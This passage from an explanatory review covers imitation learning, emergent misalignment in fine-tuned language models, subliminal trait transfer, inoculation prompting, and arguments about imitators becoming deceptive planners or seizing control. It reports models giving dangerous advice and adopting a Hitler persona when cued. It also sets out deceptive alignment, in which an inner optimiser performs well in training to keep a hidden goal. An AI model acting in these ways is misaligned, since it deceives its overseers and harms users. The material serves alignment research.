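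On MountainCar and Hopper, scoring by reward found the true causes within tens of runs. Querying the demonstrator also did better than DAgger with the same number of queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Scoring by reward helped in all three Atari games, but querying the demonstrator didn't work there. The method also needs inputs that separate the true causes from the misleading cues, and raw camera images don't do this. Scoring by reward also requires a reward, and developers often use demonstrations because they don't have one.

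Later researchers tried to avoid these requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with clones that copy the previous action, and its remedy needs no new runs. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues varied the starting state to identify misleading inputs and hide them. They proved that, under certain assumptions, this method never hides a true cause.

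### The same fault in learned rewards

A learned reward can also depend on a misleading cue, and optimising that reward then makes the consequences worse. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards on comparisons between pairs of runs instead of on demonstrations. They modelled a person's choice between two runs using the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, taking each run's total reward as its value.

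In three simulated robot tasks, the learner received 52,326 comparisons based on a known true reward. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
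| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward gave the worse policy a higher score in every task, so poor optimisation wasn't the cause. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast because speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data.

In the feeding task, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, and even behind it. Nearly all the training runs approached the mouth from the front, so the learner couldn't easily tell whether the spoon should be close to the mouth or as far back as possible. If $d$ is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, rewards of $-|d|$ and $-d$ are equal whenever $d$ is positive, but ten centimetres behind the mouth they are −10 and +10. Demonstrations by a competent carer would have left the same ambiguity.

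Validation accuracy predicted these failures poorly. A reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5% that had learned from less data. Hiding irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance on the reaching task but not on the feeding task, because the misleading input in feeding was the spoon's position, which is relevant. For the scratching task, neither more data nor a larger reward model was enough. Performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether the robot had scratched successfully.

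Even a correct reward can leave the goal ambiguous. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent can learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

### Do larger models and datasets remove these faults?

Scale does reduce failures in driving. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) compared driving policies of different sizes in closed loop, where each policy's actions affected what it met next. Failures fell as a power law in training compute, so each doubling of compute removed about the same fraction of the remaining failures. Policies that predicted better also drove better, unlike Wang's clones. The two findings are compatible because Wang's clones differed in what they could see, while these policies differed in size.

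The choice of data matters as well as the amount. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adding rare driving scenarios helped more than adding scenarios at random.

Experiments with robots show more clearly why many demonstrations may not be enough. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded episodes from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three such policies consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

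Xing and colleagues blame the way the collection is divided. Each laboratory has its own camera angles and its own tasks, so the view alone can indicate the task, and a policy can ignore the instruction. For two equal datasets with no overlap, they measured the link between relevant factors $u$ and irrelevant factors $v$ as

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ is the total variety within the datasets, measured in bits. If each dataset has one task and one camera angle, $C$ is 0 and the link is perfect. With eight equally common tasks and eight equally common angles in each, $C$ is 12 and the link falls to 0.25. The number of episodes doesn't appear in the formula. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise concludes that more data reduces the problem only when it adds the relevant variation.

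Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, tested that idea on a real robot. They describe a gripper that closes on nothing and lifts anyway, because in successful demonstrations a lift always follows the gripper closing. This is the same kind of error as in the brake light example. They added three kinds of variation to the training data: distracting objects in the wrist camera's view, more detailed instructions, and pieces of random or failed runs relabelled with what the robot actually did.

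| Training data | Task success | Distracted by a nearby object | Lifts after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| With general noise or hidden inputs | 44% | 60% | 82% |
| With distracting objects | 52% | 36% | 80% |
| With detailed instructions | 54% | 62% | 78% |
| With relabelled runs | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| With all three additions | 84% | 20% | 24% |

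Each figure comes from only 50 trials, but the largest differences are well outside the margins of error. Adding distracting objects mainly reduced distraction, and adding relabelled runs mainly reduced empty lifts, while adding general noise reduced neither by much. Even with all three additions, the robot lifted nothing about a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that relabelling a failed run can't teach the robot to recover from it, because someone still has to record the correction.

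## Can narrow training examples change a language model's behaviour in general?

Training a language model on a few thousand examples of one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the model, the data and the test. The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning applied to text. Training on coding examples can change what the model says to someone who is bored or needs money, even though the examples don't cover those conversations, because the same network produces both kinds of answer.

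### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training data. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

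The test questions were open-ended: one asked how to make a quick buck, and another offered the model a single wish. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was only 6% on the 48 questions registered in advance, which is the better guide to how far the change had spread. The effect also differs from a jailbreak, in which a user talks a model out of its refusals. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse directly harmful requests.

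Betley and colleagues trained two control models, the first on secure answers to the same requests. The second was trained on the same insecure answers, but the users now asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned. Since the second was trained on the same insecure code, the code alone couldn't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request made the difference, because a well-meaning assistant might write insecure code for a teacher but would be unlikely to give it to an unsuspecting user.

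A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose the language model's answers come from a mixture of characters, where character $k$ has weight $w_k$ and gives answer $y$ to request $x$ with probability $p_k(y \mid x)$. Training on one example changes the logarithm of the character's weight in proportion to

$$\frac{w_k\,p_k(y \mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(y \mid x)} - w_k$$

The fraction is the posterior probability that character $k$ wrote the answer. Suppose a malicious character has a weight of 0.01 and adds an unrequested flaw half the time, while a helpful one does so 1% of the time. After an unrequested flaw, the posterior for the malicious character is 0.34, so training pushes its weight up by 0.33. If a teacher asks for the flaw and both characters comply 90% of the time, the posterior stays at 0.01 and the push is zero. A real network has no such list of characters and weights, so the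 calculation only illustrates the idea. An inverse reinforcement learner faces the same problem, because what an action reveals depends on what else could explain it.

Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, on the teaching version of the data and found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. But when they put each question inside a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The model trained on secure code stayed near zero in both tests, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching version reached only 0.3%. So at least in GPT-4.1, the stated purpose partly confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled the training data instead of preventing it.

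Training on harmless data can also cause the effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned. They suggest that the model still interprets such answers as malicious. Alternatively, odd tastes and unpleasant views may tend to appear together in the model's pretraining text, in which case the effect has little to do with intent.

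### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for something like these characters inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect isn't specific to code, since training on bad advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, also made the model broadly misaligned. After training on wrong car advice, it suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed in much the same way, so the cause can't simply be that fine-tuning weakens safety training.

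Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also made o3-mini, a reasoning model, misaligned in many of the fields tested, even though no demonstrator had supplied any text. This makes it less likely that the trait always comes from hidden clues in a bad demonstrator's wording.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, so researchers can add it or subtract it while the model runs, which they call steering. The search went like this:

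1. Measure 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and keep the 1,000 or so whose activity rose most on the test questions.
2. Steer the original model with each of these and see which make it misaligned while its answers stay coherent.
3. Keep the ten with the strongest effect, and check that subtracting them reduces misalignment in the fine-tuned models.
4. Look at the text that activates each one most.

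The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm. Before answering, the reasoning models sometimes wrote about adopting a "bad boy" persona.

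On this account, a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, because this lowers the training loss. Those characters also do other bad things. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

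These experiments show that the features can control misalignment. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning causes misalignment through these features, since a feature found in an already misaligned model might only reflect the result of fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona directions before fine-tuning and comparing them with random directions.

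It is less clear why the model doesn't learn only the narrow rule "write insecure code". According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), earlier work found that the broad solution is more stable and reaches a lower training loss than the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule to try to reach a narrower solution. They found no strong run that was better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss, though their search can't rule one out.

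Harmful training may damage the model's ability to keep characters apart, rather than promote a particular bad one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by training a model on harmful data while forcing it to keep answering questionnaires as each character originally would, then checking whether the assistant still turns harmful. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested.

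### How often does it happen?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. They had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, it described tracking the person down with a gun. Because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat worse, they counted only the difference between the insecure and secure versions.

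Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B were consistently affected. Three other models changed with only one of two random seeds. Larger models were more susceptible overall, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity, but being small doesn't reliably protect a model. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned by the same test, although that test also asks about harm and safety and so overlaps with the training. Wang and colleagues cite other work in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent. The apparent threshold of 200 billion parameters may therefore hold only for insecure code.

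*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment also change substantially with the judge model or threshold used to score the same answers, and that these rates don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

Training only on bad examples is also unrealistic. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument that experimenters should mix in benign data, as developers would in practice. Most of the evidence comes from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3, so it doesn't show how easily the flagship models of late 2026 would change.

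### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from examples that contain no sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned only on those numbers also came to prefer owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the filtering, which discards any answer containing anything except correctly formatted three-digit numbers. Teachers can pass on misalignment in the same way, and the data can be code or written reasoning instead of numbers.

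Transfer works mainly when the teacher and student start as the same model. A mathematical argument shows why. Suppose both start with parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes a small step $\Delta$ in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss for some trait. For an input $x$, let $J(x)$ be the table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then shift by about $J(x)\Delta$. If the student takes one step, with learning rate $\eta$, to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, it moves by

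$$\Delta_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\right]\Delta$$

and therefore

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert J(x)\Delta \rVert^2\right] \ge 0$$

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs. To a first approximation, its step also lowers the loss for the trait or leaves it unchanged. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a similar derivation, in which the shared starting point matters because it gives the teacher and student the same $J$.

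For example, suppose a parameter $a$ sets how much a model likes owls, and the model's number output is $0.1a + b$. The teacher raises $a$ by 1, so its number output rises by 0.1. A student that matches this output by gradient descent raises $b$ by about 0.099 and $a$ by about 0.01. The student now likes owls slightly more, although it was trained only on a number. In a model whose number output is $-0.1a + b$ instead, the same training would lower $a$ by about 0.01.

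The proof covers a single small training step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student received only random noise as input and learned to match three extra teacher outputs unrelated to the digit classes. It still classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

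At each step, the researchers compared the update direction that would best match the teacher with the one that would best improve digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly the same way on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the shared part from each update, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. In this network, a tiny but persistent overlap was enough to pass the trait to the student.

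The overlap can also be too small to matter. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) had a student copy only the digit answers of a teacher that had learned to confuse trousers with sandals. Ordinary convolutional networks passed on essentially none of the confusion, while a narrow, simpler network passed on about 40% of it. So even when the student and teacher share a starting point, the data the student sees must also reveal part of the teacher's change.

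### Is subliminal learning an artefact?

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the effect to one direction in a language model's activations. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in that direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar one. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher's activations as it wrote the numbers, the student learned almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed over half of the preference.

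Steering also helped to predict which traits would transfer. It failed to make four of the 16 animals the model's favourite, and the student didn't acquire a preference for any of those four.

Nief and colleagues are more sceptical. Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits its complexity. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw transfer only with low-rank training. Transfer depended on context too. One student model, trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, named wolves 50% of the time when tested with the same system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) as in training. With an empty system prompt, it named them 13% of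 the time, close to the 9% baseline.

These results suggest that subliminal learning is an unreliable way for a trait to spread between language models. But calling the effect an "artefact" in general is too strong, since the digit network learned its trait without LoRA. Nief and colleagues also couldn't check the commercial models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

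Another explanation was that some numbers are entangled with animals' names in the model, so raising the probability of a number might also raise the probability of a name. According to Nief and colleagues and Blank and colleagues, Schrodi and others later found that transfer persisted without entangled numbers. Transfer depended on the few places where teachers with different preferences would choose different digits, and it disappeared when the student didn't train on those places.

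### Filtering and corrective training

Removing bad examples is the obvious remedy, and it may work even if some are missed. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and saw mild misalignment once 75% of the code examples, or 25% of the health examples, were bad. Their toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, before the test questions revealed any misalignment, so it could serve as an early warning. However, filtering by content can't stop subliminal learning, because the numbers contain nothing objectionable. Removing the digits that reveal the trait would work, but someone would first have to know which trait to look for and compare the teacher with versions that lack it.

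Corrective fine-tuning can also appear to work quickly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment rate fell to 0.1%. The same number of correct health answers lowered it to 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* found that the very quick recoveries in its own experiments came largely from differences in response length. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

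Stopping training earlier avoids some of the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training on insecure code and looked for the last copy that showed no significant misalignment. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, they could keep at least 90% of the skill without the misalignment. They couldn't save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. Early stopping failed for models trained on reckless medical advice, which became misaligned well before they had learned most of the task.

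### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, developers train a model with an instruction that requests the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when the model is used. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." to the training examples. When they left out the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

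Inoculation with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and the unpopular tastes. Schreiber and Goldstein report that misalignment fell from roughly 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4.1. The models still learned the narrow task. Tan and colleagues also saw early signs that inoculation could block subliminal learning.

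The researchers think the instruction works because it makes the bad answers less surprising to the model, so training changes its general behaviour less. Treating the model as a mixture of characters gives the same result. If the instruction raises the malicious character's weight from 0.01 to 0.95 in that context, an insecure answer raises it by only another 0.05, compared with 0.33 without the instruction.

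As this explanation predicts, the wording of the instruction matters. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a nearly identical one that didn't mention them failed. Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the more strongly an instruction brings out a trait before training, the better it suppresses the trait afterwards. This is a practical problem because a well-behaved model may refuse to follow such an instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation instructions often failed to bring out the bad behaviour, although asking for a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

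### What the remedies leave behind

Several remedies hide misalignment from ordinary tests without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues asked models the same questions with and without a cue that resembled the training data.

| Training | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
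| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Answer as a Python string | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code and then 10,000 chat examples | Answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Note about class materials | Near zero | 7.1% |

Corrective training did much better than dilution here, leaving a remainder of only 0.41%. The cue can also be a subject instead of a format. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest normal. It then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but none to someone bored on a road trip.

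Cues can also bring out a trait in inoculated models. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless-looking answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the same answer format as those 90, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. When training included the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten runs produced models that did so at most 1% of the time. Restoring the instruction at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%.

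Training on the model's own answers reduces misalignment but doesn't eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against telling obvious lies, using lies written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by another model. When they repeated the inoculation instruction in the test, the version trained on its own lies gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared with about 22% for the version trained on the other model's lies. This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation in production training, probably with answers its models wrote themselves.

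Developers can add cues to their tests, but they may not guess the right ones. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also made some of the inoculated models act as Hitler again.

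## Could a system trained to imitate humans become a dangerous planner?

A system that accurately imitates people would probably not take over the world, since no person ever has. This is much less certain if the system imitates people inaccurately, if someone prompts it to imitate a dangerous person, or if developers train it further with reinforcement learning.

The models trained on insecure code picked up bad traits from bad examples. The worry about planners is that even ordinary demonstrations could produce a dangerous one, because training might create an inner optimiser, a process inside the trained model that searches for ways to reach a goal.

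### Krueger's argument

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, set out the argument in three steps:

1. Suppose a flexible model with a preference for simple explanations learns to imitate human decisions. It should end up approximating the process that produces those decisions, and that process involves planning.
2. The approximation probably won't be exactly right.
3. The model may therefore contain a planner whose aims don't match people's. Such a planner is likely to pursue instrumental goals, meaning things that help with almost any aim, such as money or control.

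A person might plan only a limited time ahead, or see a limit to how good an outcome can get. A model trained to imitate that person might learn to plan without that limit.

Suppose a manager never looks more than 30 days ahead, and every recorded decision concerns a job that pays off within that time. A planner with a 30-day limit and a planner with no limit then predict the same choices. Later, each planner is offered control of a supplier, which costs 100 and returns 1 a day. The limited planner values this at 30 − 100 = −70 and declines, while the unlimited planner expects a profit after day 100 and goes ahead.

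Krueger gave three reasons why the problem might not be serious. People may rely on context that the model can't see, so the model's solution may look very different from human planning. Mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless. Developers could also choose models that can't learn to plan. He said he was quite uncertain how much the issue mattered.

He later clarified that he was worried about superhuman planning, which he thought was probably simpler to describe than human planning. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise expected a true description of a person to be complex.

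In the same exchange, another participant replied that a Bayesian predictor would quickly reject the superhuman planner, because people's recorded behaviour doesn't include taking over the world. How quickly depends on the data. Suppose describing the human limits takes 20 extra bits, so the superhuman planner starts out about a million times more probable than the limited one. If the limited planner gives a person's actual choice a probability of 0.9 and the superhuman one gives it 0.1, each such choice shifts the odds towards the limited planner by a factor of 9, and seven are enough to make it more probable. But only choices for which the two planners' predictions differ count, and the manager's record contains none.

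Krueger called this "a very good argument" but was unsure whether it was decisive. He suspected that neural networks often learn in sudden leaps, so a network might learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning, with a dangerous period in between. For ordinary cloning, this period matters only if training stops too early, because the model's outputs don't affect the world while it learns from fixed records. It would matter more with a method like DAgger, which puts partly trained policies in control.

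### Why might training produce a planner?

Training could favour a planner if the situations are too varied for memorised responses. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrated this with a simple model. Suppose training has a total of $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, and the environment contains $N$ kinds of situation that each need a different policy. It can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search process that contributes $x$ bits in whatever situation arises, and divide the rest among the $N$ situations. The best choice is

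$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

If $f(x) = 50x$, for example, each bit of search requires $50/N$ bits of tuning per situation, so search is worthwhile whenever there are more than 50 kinds of situation, and human writing contains far more than 50.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggested that predicting people might require something like human judgement inside the model, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another". This supports the first step of Krueger's argument, but it doesn't show that the motives would control the model's own behaviour, since a novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without acting on the murderer's motives.

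### Cohen and Hutter: a takeover would be bad imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person on both counts. Since training pushes the system to be indistinguishable from people, Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts a catastrophe should have to justify every step.

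Random errors are unlikely to add up to a takeover. Suppose a takeover required 20 particular departures from human behaviour, each with a chance of one in 1,000. If the departures were independent, the chance of all 20 would be $10^{-60}$. If a planner inside the model caused all of them, the chance could be nearly as high as the chance that the planner exists. This is why most of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer involve a process inside the imitator taking over its behaviour.

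### Do people lack the desire to seize control, or only the ability?

Grilo (2024) shared a preprint of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on the Effective Altruism Forum more than a year before *AI Magazine* published the paper. A commenter there named Matthew agreed with the conclusion but thought the argument was weak. He wrote that no human has ever controlled humanity because no human has been able to, so we can't learn from history what people would do with that ability.

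A defender of the paper replied that people gain less and less from extra wealth, so someone with $10 million has little reason to take risks to get $10 trillion, and a good imitator would share that attitude. Matthew accepted that this would make imitators cautious about large risks. But he expected at least one person in ten to be willing to take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could keep and spend it. Neither had data on the question.

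The objection weakens Cohen and Hutter's argument about tyranny more than their argument about extinction. A record of people who never had the chance to seize control is consistent with both a planner that would seize it if it could and one that never would. But the claim that few people would accept extinction is about motives, and Matthew broadly agreed with it, so imitation offers better protection against extinction than against tyranny.

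Matthew expected imitators to be safe because they wouldn't have "godlike powers". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that imitation keeps a system at a human level. An imitator could use software tools and fast search, and millions of copies could exchange information much faster than people can. Even without those advantages, the chess models played better than any of their demonstrators, though chess is a narrow domain.

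Even if an imitator works only at human speed, 10,000 copies of it can do about five years of full-time work in an hour. No demonstrator has ever had copies of themselves to work with, so the imitator would have to extrapolate from their behavior to its own situation.

### Would an accurate imitator keep the human limits?

Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's argument in terms of simplicity. "Accomplish X optimally" is often simpler than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator may infer that some recorded actions were optimal. It would then pursue X optimally in similar situations, which typically means taking control of everything that could help.

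They object that the model has to explain the whole dataset. A rule that people act like people in most situations, but like perfect optimisers in a few special ones, is more complicated than a rule that they always act like people. A dataset of only optimal actions would avoid this problem, but people generally can't recognise which actions are optimal, so it is unclear how anyone could build such a dataset.

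Cohen and Hutter also object that no human action has ever been optimal in the sense the argument needs. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is trying hard, but hasn't taken over the world to make sure the paper is good. They think the argument relies on ordinary competence when describing the training data and on unlimited optimisation when describing the result.

These replies are strong against the version of the argument they state, which matches Krueger's later remark that superhuman planning is simpler. They are weaker against his original post, which said only that the learned process would be slightly wrong. In the manager example, the unlimited planner fits every recorded decision, so the model has no special exception to account for.

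Cohen and Hutter consider a similar possibility, though they don't attribute it to Krueger. A model might settle on a wrong explanation that is only a small edit away from the right one. They answer that an advanced learning algorithm would probably make the edit, because training rewards the explanation that best fits the data. This works if the data contain decisions that the two explanations predict differently. People do turn down long-term opportunities, stop work on projects that are good enough and refuse to harm others for gain, so a broad dataset should contain many such decisions, though a narrow one may not.

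*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) provides some evidence that learners can lose a demonstrator's restraint. It compares learners that imitate a safe teacher with learners that imitate a teacher who does the same tasks but ignores safety. The experiments used a mathematical control problem, a simulated quadcopter that had to avoid high-risk areas, and the language model LLaMA-3.2 doing customer-management tasks. In all three, the two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new ones.

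This fits Krueger's worry that a learner may keep the ability to do a task but lose a limit on how to do it. However, the limits in these experiments were rules about particular risks, and none of the learners had to plan better than a person.

### Could a planner hide during training?

Hubinger and colleagues described a more deliberate kind of failure, which they called deceptive alignment. An inner optimiser might have a different goal from the one it was trained for, yet do well in training so that training doesn't change its goal. They listed three necessary conditions:

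1. The inner optimiser's goal extends beyond the next change to its parameters.
2. The inner optimiser can model the fact that training selects it for some objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
3. The inner optimiser expects the threat of modification to end.

In their example, a robot on a small grid is trained to reach corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It makes five runs, and training can change it after each of the first two but not after that. If the robot goes to B on the first run, training replaces its goal and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its goal and reaches B on the other three.

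Cohen and Hutter point out that this example involves reinforcement learning, and that evidence about one kind of training doesn't automatically apply to another. This is fair, although Hubinger and colleagues said inner optimisers could appear outside reinforcement learning. They also described deceptive alignment only as possible and called their analysis speculative.

Cohen and Hutter apply the idea to imitation by imagining a network with a "subimitator", which works out what a person would do, and a "subagent", which decides whether to pass that answer on. They then raise two objections.

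One objection is that the subagent wouldn't need beliefs about a world that continues after the prediction, or about its own place in that world, because training keeps it only if it helps the network predict human actions. It could do this equally well if it treated the network's calculation as its entire environment. Hubinger and colleagues' first condition, a goal that outlasts a parameter change, supports this objection. They weren't sure what would encourage such a goal, but thought the most likely cause was a task that requires planning across several runs, and ordinary cloning doesn't require such planning.

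A language model may still learn the relevant facts. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system that forecasts technology shares. Data about current AI would improve its forecasts and could also teach it about its own situation. Similarly, the human writing used to train a language model includes descriptions of how developers train and deploy such models. This knowledge makes the second and third conditions easier to satisfy, but it doesn't give the model a long-term goal.

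The other objection is that training would gradually remove the subagent. During training, the right decision is always to pass on the subimitator's answer, so a constant "yes" would work just as well. Cohen and Hutter expect training to replace the subagent with something simpler, or to reuse its parameters to make better predictions. The subagent has only one acceptable decision at each step, so it can't use its decisions to control how training changes it.

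A small calculation shows where this argument is strong and where it is less certain. Suppose the subagent passes on the human prediction with probability $g$, and otherwise substitutes its own. If the subimitator gives the recorded action a probability of $p$ and the subagent's substitute gives it $q$, the loss is

$$L = -\log\big(g\,p + (1-g)\,q\big)$$

If $g = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is an adjustable number inside the network, training pushes $z$ upwards with a force of

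$$\frac{(p-q)\,g(1-g)}{g\,p + (1-g)\,q}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, the force is about 0.08 when $g$ is 0.9, but only 0.0008 when $g$ is 0.999. Training therefore makes the subagent more obedient, but this particular force almost disappears once the subagent obeys.

That resembles what Hubinger and colleagues called crystallisation. Once an inner optimiser always does what training rewards, its real goal has little effect on its output, so training does little to change that goal. In the alternative, internalisation, training adjusts the goal until it matches the intended one. Cohen and Hutter think internalisation is likely even after crystallisation, because other pressures remain. For example, many training methods favour simpler networks, and unused parameters could become useful elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that deception uses extra computation, but thought the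 amount might be small on complex tasks. Neither paper measures these pressures in a trained network.

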